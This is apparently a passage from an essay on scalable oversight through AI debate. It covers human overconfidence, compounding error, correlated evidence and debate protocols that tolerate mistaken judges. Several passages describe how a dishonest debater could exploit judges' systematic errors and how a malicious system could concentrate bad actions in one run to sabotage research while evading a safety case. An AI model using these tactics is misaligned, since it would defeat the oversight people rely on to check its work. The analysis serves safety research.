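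The students' certain answers were also more accurate on the randomly selected city questions, but many were still wrong. When students were 100% confident, they were wrong 27.6% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 9.2% of the time on the city questions. The theory allows for these errors because it holds that certain answers come from memory and simple logic, and either can fail on an ordinary question.

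Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions might have been easier, since students got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions. People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. Gigerenzer and his co-authors had already found that overconfidence returned when they looked only at 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones. That result doesn't settle the matter, because picking out hard questions also selects misleading ones.

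Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results on questions that researchers had chosen with 35 on questions drawn at random. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. When they matched the harder sets for difficulty, overconfidence was 10 points for chosen questions and 5 for random ones. How questions are selected therefore affects overconfidence apart from their difficulty, but it doesn't explain all of it.

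They argue that much of what remains is a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, so people will look overconfident on any set of questions they happen to do badly on. After correcting some of their own data for this and for errors at the ends of the scale, they predicted only 3 points of overconfidence on random questions so hard that people got half of them wrong. They admit that each correction relies on assumptions, and that mistakes can accumulate when corrections are combined.

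### How much error remains at 100%

The choice of questions probably accounts for a large part of the highest error rates. In the German experiment, the error rate was 28% with one choice of questions and 9% with the other, although the two sets also differed in subject and difficulty. Removing the deceptive questions from the 1977 results also lowered the error rates, but not to near the levels implied by the stated odds.

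Random error might account for most of the remaining 9%, since errors of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated could produce about that many mistakes on their own. But there is good evidence that random error doesn't explain all overconfidence. In *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) calculated how much overconfidence random error alone would produce in a new study, and found clearly more than that. Budescu and Wallsten had helped devise the random-error explanation, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. Harvey (1997), reviewing the debate, also concluded that some overconfidence remains when researchers choose questions properly.

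The 1977 experiments with odds are particularly hard to explain by random error. Odds have no upper limit, so errors could not pile up at a maximum. On the log-odds scale, accuracy rose only about a ninth as much as stated confidence. In a simple model with normally distributed errors, random error would explain this only if the errors in stated log-odds had about eight times the variance of the real differences in reliability. Some of that error could come from differences between people, because one person may write 1,000:1 where another with the same doubts writes 20:1, but the stated odds would still be mostly noise.

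Part of the problem may be that people don't mean "100%" literally. At the end of the German experiment, the students estimated how many of the answers in each confidence category they had got right. For the answers they had marked as 100% certain, their average estimate was 93%, and the correct figure over both sets of questions was 88.8%. They were still too optimistic, but much less so than their original ratings implied.

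On this evidence, the bias towards certainty is real but may be fairly small on ordinary questions. Nobody can measure it precisely, because the estimates of random error depend on assumptions about the bias. The corrections don't make answers given with certainty reliable. Even on randomly drawn questions, about 9% of these answers are wrong, roughly ninety times the 0.1% that a claim of 99.9% would imply.

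### Why the cause matters

A random error still produces a wrong answer. If a judge in an AI debate reports being certain that a false step is true, training rewards the wrong debater, whether the judge misread the step, rounded up from 90% or was tricked. A protocol that can tolerate one error in a thousand judgments will fail if one in twenty-five is wrong, whatever the cause.

Each kind of error needs a different remedy. A majority vote removes most independent slips, but if a misleading question fools all the judges, they need a different question or a better explanation. Compression distorts the number a judge gives but needn't change which side the judge favours, so a record of past judgments can help correct the scale if the new task is similar. When judges say "100%" loosely, it may help to ask how many of a hundred such answers they would expect to get wrong.

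Warnings and rewards look less promising. Gigerenzer and his co-authors warned half the students that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but this made no measurable difference to their confidence. They also offered some students a prize for the best performance. Those who heard about the prize but not the warning became more confident without getting more answers right. Friedman's warning to security officials helped, but only a little.

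People look much better when questions are drawn at random, but a debate can't offer that protection, because a dishonest debater, like a quiz writer, looks for cases where a normally reliable cue fails.

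## How small errors add up over a long argument

If a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, a dishonest debater needs to get only one false step past the judge. The longer the argument, the more reliable each judgment has to be. Even when the probability of misjudging a single step (the per-step error) seems negligible, at least one mistake can be almost certain in a long argument.

### Arguments that need every step

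Suppose an argument has n steps, each with probability ε of error, and that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The chance that all n steps are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
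| 99.9999% | 99.998% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 84% | 3% | Practically zero |

Over 20 steps, it hardly matters whether a judge is right 99.9% or 99.9999% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, a judge with 99.9% accuracy will probably make a mistake, and one with 99.9999% accuracy almost certainly won't.

The 84% in the last row is how often people in one of the 1977 experiments were right when they gave odds of 1,000:1. Taken literally, those odds imply a 98% chance of getting 20 such judgments all right, but at 84% accuracy the chance would be 3%. The 84% comes from trivia questions and is only an illustration here.

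If each of n steps has an error probability of ε, the chance of at least one error is at most nε, the expected number of errors, whether or not the errors are independent. A per-step error probability of at most 1 in 100,000 therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of any error in 1,000 steps. The limit is close to the exact probability when the errors are independent and nε is small. It is useless at 84% accuracy, where 20 steps give a limit of 3.2, because a probability can't exceed 1.

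When steps differ in reliability, the weakest ones matter most. If an argument has 19 steps that are each 99.99% reliable and one that is 90% reliable, the chance of every step being right is just under 90%, and making the 19 good steps perfect would add only 0.2 percentage points.

A conclusion can be true even if one step in the argument for it is wrong. A judge may accept a bad reason for a true claim, and some arguments have enough independent support that their conclusions hold even if several subclaims are false. The formula gives the chance that every step in a chain is sound, which is what matters when nothing else supports the conclusion.

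### When errors overlap

Errors in real arguments are rarely independent. Suppose all 20 steps of an argument rely on one reference manual, which has a 1% chance of being the wrong edition, and nothing else can go wrong. Each step then has a 1% chance of error, but the errors all occur together, so the chance of at least one error is also 1%. It would be 18% if the errors were independent, and 20% if no two could occur together. When an argument needs every step, shared errors therefore make it more likely to hold, provided the chance of error at each step stays the same.

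The opposite is true when several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion and any one of them might be enough. If one is misleading, the others may reveal it, but an error they all share undermines them all at once.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of AI systems researching whether their successors are safe. Ten papers each give evidence that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, the true probability is much higher, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is accurate.

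The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the system is scheming. Each paper is certain to reassure readers if the system is safe, and has a 20% chance of doing so if it is scheming. One reassuring paper lowers the probability of scheming to about 2%, and ten independent ones lower it to about 1 in 88 million. Now suppose each paper still has a 20% chance of wrongly reassuring readers, but 5 of those 20 percentage points come from a shared assumption that would mislead all ten. The ten papers then lower the probability only to about 1 in 180, and another ninety with the same assumption would hardly change it.

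Errors in different papers can be correlated because the AI systems involved may share training data and weights (the numbers a system learns in training), because human reviewers have the same biases, or because a whole field uses the same methods. Checking the papers two at a time may miss some of these correlations. If someone tosses two fair coins, seeing one doesn't help you predict whether they match, but seeing both shows you whether they do. Similarly, errors can be related across a group of papers even when the errors in any two of them are independent. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an AI system chose them, people would have to trust its choice.

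The ten papers are a thought experiment, and nobody has yet measured how strongly errors in AI-written safety research are correlated. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as an open question how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and expects the answer to depend on the subject. AISI also warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time.

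### How people judge combined probabilities

Most people don't seem to have a good feel for how probabilities combine, which makes it harder to notice when a long argument is fragile. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws all succeed only 48% of the time. Most also preferred the even chance to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time.

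The differences between these bets are small, so the choices show the direction of the bias better than its size. People's estimates seem to stay too close to the probability of a single draw, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, used pictures of partly black spinners to measure how far people misjudge the chance of several events all happening. When three spinners each had a 12.5% chance of landing on black, the chance that all three would do so was 0.2%, but the average estimate was 8%. In at least one of the twelve sets of spinners, 78% of participants rated the combination clearly more likely than its least likely part, which is impossible. Even those who mostly avoided this mistake put the 0.2% chance at about 2%, on average.

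The same people judged single spinners quite accurately, so their trouble was with combining the numbers. The results were similar whether the spinners stood for a lottery or for the risk of illness from a toxic waste site. Fischhoff also asked for the chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would land on black, the question that most resembles asking whether a long argument contains a mistake. The average answer was 67%, but the participants' own estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6%.

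In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that more experience with individual events made people better at judging which combinations of them were more likely, but did not stop people from overestimating the probabilities of those combinations. Someone could therefore become very good at checking the individual steps of an argument and still trust long arguments too much.

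People have similar trouble with risks that build up over time. In *Understanding cumulative risk*, McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) compare two drugs whose yearly risks of a side effect, 1% and 3%, grow to about 10% and 26% over ten years. They also describe a study by Shaklee and Fischhoff in which only half the participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy with a given contraceptive falls the longer a couple relies on it.

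Others overestimate the combined risk. In experiments by Doyle that McCloy and colleagues review, people most often worked out the chance of at least one disaster by multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years. This gives too high an answer, and some estimates went above 100%. For small risks it is a good shortcut, and it is the same calculation as the limit nε. At half a percent a year for 50 years, it gives 25%, when the correct figure is 22%.

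Even specialists use the shortcut of adding small probabilities together. In *Narrative visualizations* (2025), Fansher, Walls and colleagues tested ways of explaining the risk of catching Covid at a Thanksgiving dinner. Their materials gave a 40% risk for a dinner of ten in a community where 4% were infected, which is ten times 4%. If the guests' chances of being infected were independent, the chance that at least one was infected would be 34%. It would be lower if several guests came from one household, since they would tend to be infected together. Fansher and colleagues also note that people underestimate accumulated risks on average, but that this average may combine one group whose estimates are far too low with another whose estimates are slightly too high.

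Some people average probabilities that they should add. Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, although it can't be less likely than either. The pattern of their mistakes fits averaging. Experiments from 2024 used an imaginary infection that people had a 58% chance of catching from a flea bite. Some participants also saw how much of the 58% came from each of seven kinds of flea, around 8% each. On average, these participants judged infection less likely than the others did, even though the total was the same.

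Most respondents still answered close to 58%. A minority gave far lower answers, and some explained that they had averaged the seven figures. Practising a similar sum beforehand removed the effect in this scenario but only reduced it in another. A debater who lists seven separate ways a program could fail might therefore leave some judges less worried than one who states only the total.

No single correction would fix all these errors, because people use different methods in different situations, as Beyth-Marom (1981) found in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*. Most of the experiments used events with moderate probabilities, so they don't show how badly people would judge a chain of 20 steps that are each 99.9% certain. Judges can instead estimate each step and have a computer multiply the estimates, though someone still has to decide whether the steps are independent.

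### When the argument itself may be wrong

Multiplication makes it easy to produce extremely small probabilities. An engineer who needs three safety valves to fail together, each with a 1 in 100 chance, can report a risk of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

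P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it isn't.

In one example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one in a million chance of disaster. That is a thousand times the risk in the report.

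If a report puts the risk at one in a million, and its argument has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the overall risk depends on how high the risk would be if the argument failed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The formula also applies to probabilities near one. Suppose a proof, if read correctly, leaves a one in a million chance that its claim is false, but the judge misreads one proof in a thousand. If the claim is true half the time when the judge misreads the proof, the judge should be about 99.95% sure of it, not 99.9999%.

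It is hard to say how often serious arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction is an imperfect measure, because many flawed papers are never retracted and some retractions are for misconduct. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, and suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation by risk analysts. That rate is an educated guess, but even a much lower one can matter in a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, used about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which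 is over a million times its upper limit on the risk.

When a stated probability is extremely small, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong can matter far more than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in connection with the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the reasoning had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, the risk given a mistake would have to be below 10⁻³¹ for the overall risk to be that small.

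A flaw in an argument that something is safe doesn't make disaster likely. If someone finds an error in a proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, it is still safe to drop the pencil. Without the argument, we go back to the probability of disaster we assigned before, which may already have been very low.

The reply is correct about pencils, and the last row of the table shows why. If the risk was one in a million before anyone made the argument, it stays there even if the argument fails. But then the low figure comes from the earlier belief rather than the argument, and that belief needs its own support. A lottery company has such support because it knows how many tickets there are and has held many draws. Ord and colleagues say that nobody has any plausible idea of how a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. A new kind of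 accelerator or AI system has no comparable record, and people may already have suggested a way for it to cause harm.

The reply also assumes that a flaw is unrelated to the danger. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The same oversight made the calculation wrong and the explosion dangerous. Anyone who learned that the calculation was flawed should therefore have thought an unexpectedly large explosion more likely than they did before the calculation was done.

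Sometimes a flaw turns out to be harmless. The case for the older accelerator's safety relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural particle collisions. In 2005, five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't survived, which made its survival weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected analysis still supported the conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year, though it could contain mistakes too.

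The disagreement is therefore about P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Many physicists would probably say the probability is lower than that, but they would need reasons that don't depend on the safety argument.

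The argument for raising an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million may itself be wrong. Even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, weighting the two estimates accordingly gives about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

The best remedy is a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano used this approach to assess the danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced charged ones without harm. If they were stable and neutral, any that could quickly destroy the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

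If two arguments each fail one time in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a flaw, both will fail at least that often, and adding more arguments with the same flaw won't lower that risk.

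## How debate protocols allow for noisy and mistaken judges

A long argument fails if any step it depends on is wrong, but in a debate the debaters narrow their dispute to one small question, and the judge checks only that. A single wrong answer from the judge can therefore decide the debate, so any proof that debate works has to assume something about the judge's mistakes.

### Judges who are always right

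The 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues, which replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, assumes that the algorithm never makes a mistake.

One example is counting prime numbers. Debater A says how many primes there are up to some limit and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Debater B picks that half, debater A divides it again, and so on. For the numbers up to 100, seven rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge says whether it is prime.

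Now suppose the judge thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. If debater A correctly says there are 25 primes up to 100, debater B can keep choosing the half that contains 91 until the judge wrongly rules that debater A missed a prime. If debater A says 26 and counts 91 among them, debater B has no way to win. The wrong answer therefore wins even if the judge is right about the other 99 numbers.

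This doesn't contradict the 2018 proof, which takes the judge's answers as the truth. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that later proofs about debate also define what is correct by human judgments.

The more efficient a debate is, the more depends on each answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that a judge can decide a debate correctly after reading very little of it. If a circuit with a million logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits of the debate are enough. A judge who reads so little is unlikely to come across anything that would reveal a mistake.

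### Judges whose answers vary

People don't always answer the same question in the same way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a form of debate that allows for this. It is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only moderately more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, whereas the 2018 proof gave debaters unlimited time. Longer arguments need not require more human answers.

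If human answers never varied, the rules could be simple. Debater A would write out every step, debater B would point to one as wrong, and a human would check that step. To allow for variation, the 2023 paper treats each human answer as an independent random draw. For example, humans asked whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw might say yes 75% of the time.

Randomness gives a dishonest debater new ways to cheat. In one that Irving and colleagues described in 2018 but left unsolved, debater A chooses a convenient outcome at every step. Debater B can't object to any single coin toss that lands heads, even though 100 heads in a row is extremely unlikely.

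Debater A can also misstate every probability by a tiny amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that in a computation with T steps, changes of around 1/T in the probabilities of the judges' answers can change the final result by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows. Suppose a procedure asks 10,000 questions and ends in yes only if every answer is yes. If the judges always say yes, the procedure always ends in yes. If each answer instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being no, the procedure ends in no about 63% of the time. A change of 0.01 percentage points in each probability reverses the likely outcome, and nobody would notice a change that small by checking one question.

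### The K-Lipschitz condition

The protocol therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to the judges' answers. Let M be the procedure whose result the debaters dispute, and let O stand for the human judges. O(z) = 1 means that they answer yes to question z. M^O(x) = 1 means that the procedure ends in a yes on problem x when those judges answer its questions. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if, for any other set of judges O′,

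sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here sup_x means the largest difference over all problems, and sup_z the largest over all questions. If the chance of a yes changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that the whole procedure ends in a yes changes by less than K percentage points.

K is about 1 for a procedure that asks one question, chosen at random from 10,000, and returns the answer, and about 10,000 for the procedure that needs 10,000 yeses. For a majority vote, K depends on how close the vote is. If judges firmly say yes to two-thirds of the questions and no to the rest, K is only about 4, because each yes would have to become about 25 percentage points less likely before the majority changed. K is much higher when the vote is nearly tied.

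Every procedure with T steps satisfies the condition for some K of at most about T, so the condition alone doesn't exclude any procedure. The condition matters because the number of human answers depends on K.

### The protocol step by step

Debater A claims the procedure would end in a yes at least two-thirds of the time, and debater B disputes this. They go through the procedure's steps in order.

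1. Debater A states the probability that this step gives a yes, given the earlier results it depends on. If the step is a question for humans, this is a prediction of how often they would say yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds them and drops any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one debater is honest.
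3. If the result is no larger than debater A's probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. Debater B can stop the debate at this point, and should do so if its own estimate of the probability is too far from debater A's.
5. If debater B stops the debate, a simple program called the verifier puts this one question to humans many times and counts the yeses. Debater A loses if the share of yeses is too far from the stated probability, and otherwise wins.
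6. If debater B never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

Only debater A, an AI system, has to state a probability. Debater B makes its own estimates but doesn't have to state them, and the humans only answer yes or no. The shared random numbers keep debater A from choosing convenient outcomes.

In the paper's example, an AI system, Debater A, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. Debater B objects, so the question goes to human raters. Debater A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If 95% saw one, it would lose because its probability was wrong, even though those raters agreed with its decision.

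If the procedure would answer yes at least two-thirds of the time, an honest debater A wins at least 60% of debates, whatever debater B does. If it would answer yes at most one-third of the time, a dishonest debater A wins at most 40% of debates against an honest opponent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random error, taking the majority verdict of about 230 independent debates brings the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%.

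Human judges are needed only during training. When people later use the system, the two AIs still debate, but users trust debater A's answer unless debater B objects.

### The cost of counting answers

When people give odds of a million to one, those odds are a poor guide to how often they are right. This protocol avoids the problem because no person has to state an extreme probability. If debater A predicts that people will say yes 99.9% of the time, the verifier can check by counting how often they do.

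Counting takes a lot of answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number for an estimate within t of the true frequency, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Estimating a frequency to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 answers, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many answers. These figures are for the worst case, a frequency near 50%. If the true frequency is about 99.9%, roughly 4,000 answers are enough to estimate it to within 0.001.

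According to Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper, the verifier needs O(K²) human answers, meaning at most some constant times K². The constant is large because, in the proof, d = 150K and the verifier collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. The verifier then rules against debater A if the gap between the stated and counted frequencies is at least 1/(4d). The table applies these formulas to the three procedures with 10,000 questions.

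| How the answers decide the outcome | Approximate K | Gap at which debater A loses | Human answers for one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, chosen at random, decides | 1 | 1 in 600 | 20 million |
| The majority decides, with two-thirds firmly yes | 4 | 1 in 2,400 | 320 million |
| Every answer must be yes | 10,000 | 1 in 6 million | 2,000 trillion |

In all three cases, asking the 10,000 questions directly would take less work than holding the debate. Under the theorem, debate is guaranteed to save work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, and with these constants T would have to exceed 20 million even if K were 1. Smaller constants are possible. Using Hoeffding's inequality in place of the proof's own bound would cut the 20 million to about 3.3 million, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants again. The growth with K² matters more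 than the constants, because it means the protocol can't help with an argument in which every step has to be right.

The answers also have to be independent, because asking one person the same question 18,400 times mostly measures that person's memory. Developers could train a model to imitate human judges and sample it millions of times at little cost, but the imitation would have to be extremely accurate. When K is 1, a model that outputs yes 0.2 percentage points too often could make an honest debater lose.

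Counting raters' answers does not correct systematic error. If the caffeine study has a serious flaw that 90% of raters miss, debater A can include the study and correctly predict that only 10% will see a flaw. Debater A then wins, and the flawed study stays in the review. Collecting more answers would only give a more precise estimate of how many raters miss the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges give wrong answers to some of the questions.

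### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a way to handle such errors. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Debater B may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and, if the debate reaches one of them, replace the judges' answer with any other.

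The rule works because debater B can choose the questions that the judges get wrong, so a false claim that depends on their mistakes will fail. If debaters have unlimited computing power, debater A can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every choice debater B could make.

In the prime-counting debate, an ε of 1% lets debater B overwrite the answer for one number out of 100. If debater A claims 26 primes, debater B can correct the judge's answer about 91 and win. But debater A can't win with the true count of 25 either, since one wrong answer changes an exact count. Debater A could still win by claiming that there are between 20 and 30 primes. An honest debater has to win despite both the judges' real mistakes and debater B's changes, so up to 2ε of the answers can be wrong.

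Ideally, a debate would end with the question marked as unsettled when a few wrong answers could reverse the result. The UK AISI alignment team describes this as the aim in a discussion of its research agenda. A debate about the exact count of primes would then give no verdict, which is less useful than a right answer but much safer than a wrong one.

Debater B can't list in advance every answer it would overwrite, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of debater B at the start and asking it, for each question, whether to overwrite the answer. Resetting the copy each time keeps it from changing its choices as the debate develops. Testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it overwrites too many answers. However, the copy has to predict which questions will matter.

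### A fraction of which questions?

A 1% limit means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions on which debates between trained systems end.

A low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough, because trained debaters may steer debates towards the few that judges get wrong. Developers can run the trained systems to find out which questions debates end on, but they would still have to assume that judges are nearly always right about those questions, including the ones a dishonest debater has chosen because judges get them wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI systems will make errors that don't resemble human ones, so past experience may be a poor guide.

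In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Many of the questions that debate is meant to settle have no answer key, so nobody can count the judges' mistakes.

Dai also suspected that the rule might give debater B too much power. In Dai's example, an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the human judges, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so debater B could overwrite the oracle's answers to all of them. Debater A could then win only by proving the answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to human judges, but many real claims also depend on a few specific facts. The limit could instead apply separately to the questions relevant to each claim, but this requires the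 much stronger assumption that judges are reliable about every claim and not just on average.

Irving's reply offered two ways to set ε. One works when a larger team with more time and expertise can answer the same questions more accurately than ordinary judges. If developers know which distribution of questions matters, they can compare the judges' answers with the team's on a sample from it. This would reveal careless mistakes and gaps in knowledge, but not mistakes that the team shares.

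The other way is to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that developers can guard against while keeping the system useful, but the judges' real error rate may be higher. If useful work stops at an ε of 0.5% and judges are wrong 2% of the time, the guarantee fails, and the procedure would not reveal this.

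Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to describing human error with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or working beyond their ability. Those mistakes are fairly random, whereas someone manipulating a judge can cause errors in a chosen direction.

### Arguments that survive wrong answers

Some proofs assume that the argument is robust to errors instead of assuming that the judge is reliable. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single AI system, assumes that changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. It argues that this assumption is natural because a result that a few human mistakes could reverse isn't worth much. It also suggests making fragile procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, but neither method corrects a false belief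 that everyone shares.

It is unclear how many useful tasks meet this condition. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports experiments on 50 images of handwritten digits, in which a majority vote over many partial views of an image decided the result. The experimenters chose images whose result would stay the same even if about an eighth of the answers changed. They acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling views without help from an AI system.

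*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the requirement into the rules. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject support it, and debater A says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, debater A must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Debater B can then pick a paper at random from those debater A counted as support, with at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. But if debater A says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single miscounted paper could reverse the result, and debater B would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, debater A loses for making such a fragile argument.

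Deciding whether one paper supports the claim may take another argument of the same kind. With three such layers, debater B has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in one debate, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a liar with 95% probability. The proof again assumes that the judge is never wrong, so an honest debater A always wins, and a single loss shows that A lied.

A judge who makes random mistakes would make this test unreliable. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest debater has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a judge who is wrong no more than once in about 3,700 answers. Comparing how often debaters lose would work better. An honest debater would lose about 1% of the time and a liar at least 2.5%, and about 800 debates would usually be enough to tell them apart. This works only for random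 errors, since a systematic error could make an honest debater lose repeatedly at the same point.

Zhang and colleagues account for human mistakes in their proof. In their setup, a person questions a single AI system and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Each check needs a limit on how often it lets a false claim pass and another on how often the person carries it out wrongly. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. The proof shows how to balance these risks once both limits are known, but the limits have to be established for each application. The team's experiments used AI systems in place of people, so they don't show how low the limit on human mistakes could be.

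### What the safety case assumes about judges

In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues for an AI system that does research, people can't judge every debate in training, so a model that imitates them judges most debates. The sketch therefore needs a limit on how far people's judgments systematically differ from the truth, and another on how far the model's judgments systematically differ from people's. It doesn't give a number for either.

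To support the limit on human error, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics and checking the verdicts against known answers. They point out that people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects as well. Where no answers are known, researchers could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. They leave questions about values out of the sketch, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about technical research. They still expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, but are cautiously optimistic that better tools, a better choice of judges and rules that let debaters block certain questions would help.

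The sketch also uses ε for an error rate, but its ε is the share of the AI system's answers and actions that are wrong. Judges' mistakes affect this rate through training, but the sketch gives no formula for converting one into the other.

In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues try to tolerate some bad actions by choosing a setting in which a small number of them could not do serious harm. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each research run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a malicious system would not spread its bad actions at random. Over 100 runs, the same average rate allows 100 bad actions, and ten could fall in a single run. The UK AISI research agenda identifies this as the worst case, in which an advanced system controls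 where its failures occur. Buhl and colleagues try to make such planning harder by resetting the data centre after each run and continuing to train the system while it is in use.

One proposal also includes a final check, in which the system's finished research paper goes through several debates and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. The check catches fewer false papers if the judges' errors are systematic, because a paper that benefits from a shared mistake could pass every debate.

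## How prover-estimator debate depends on small errors

In the debate about counting primes, debater B always knew which half of the range had the wrong count. Real AI systems will sometimes know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for such arguments. An AI system called the estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, so the human judge never has to give a probability. But the judge still decides the last point, and the guarantee holds only if that answer is almost always right.

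### Flaws that neither side can find

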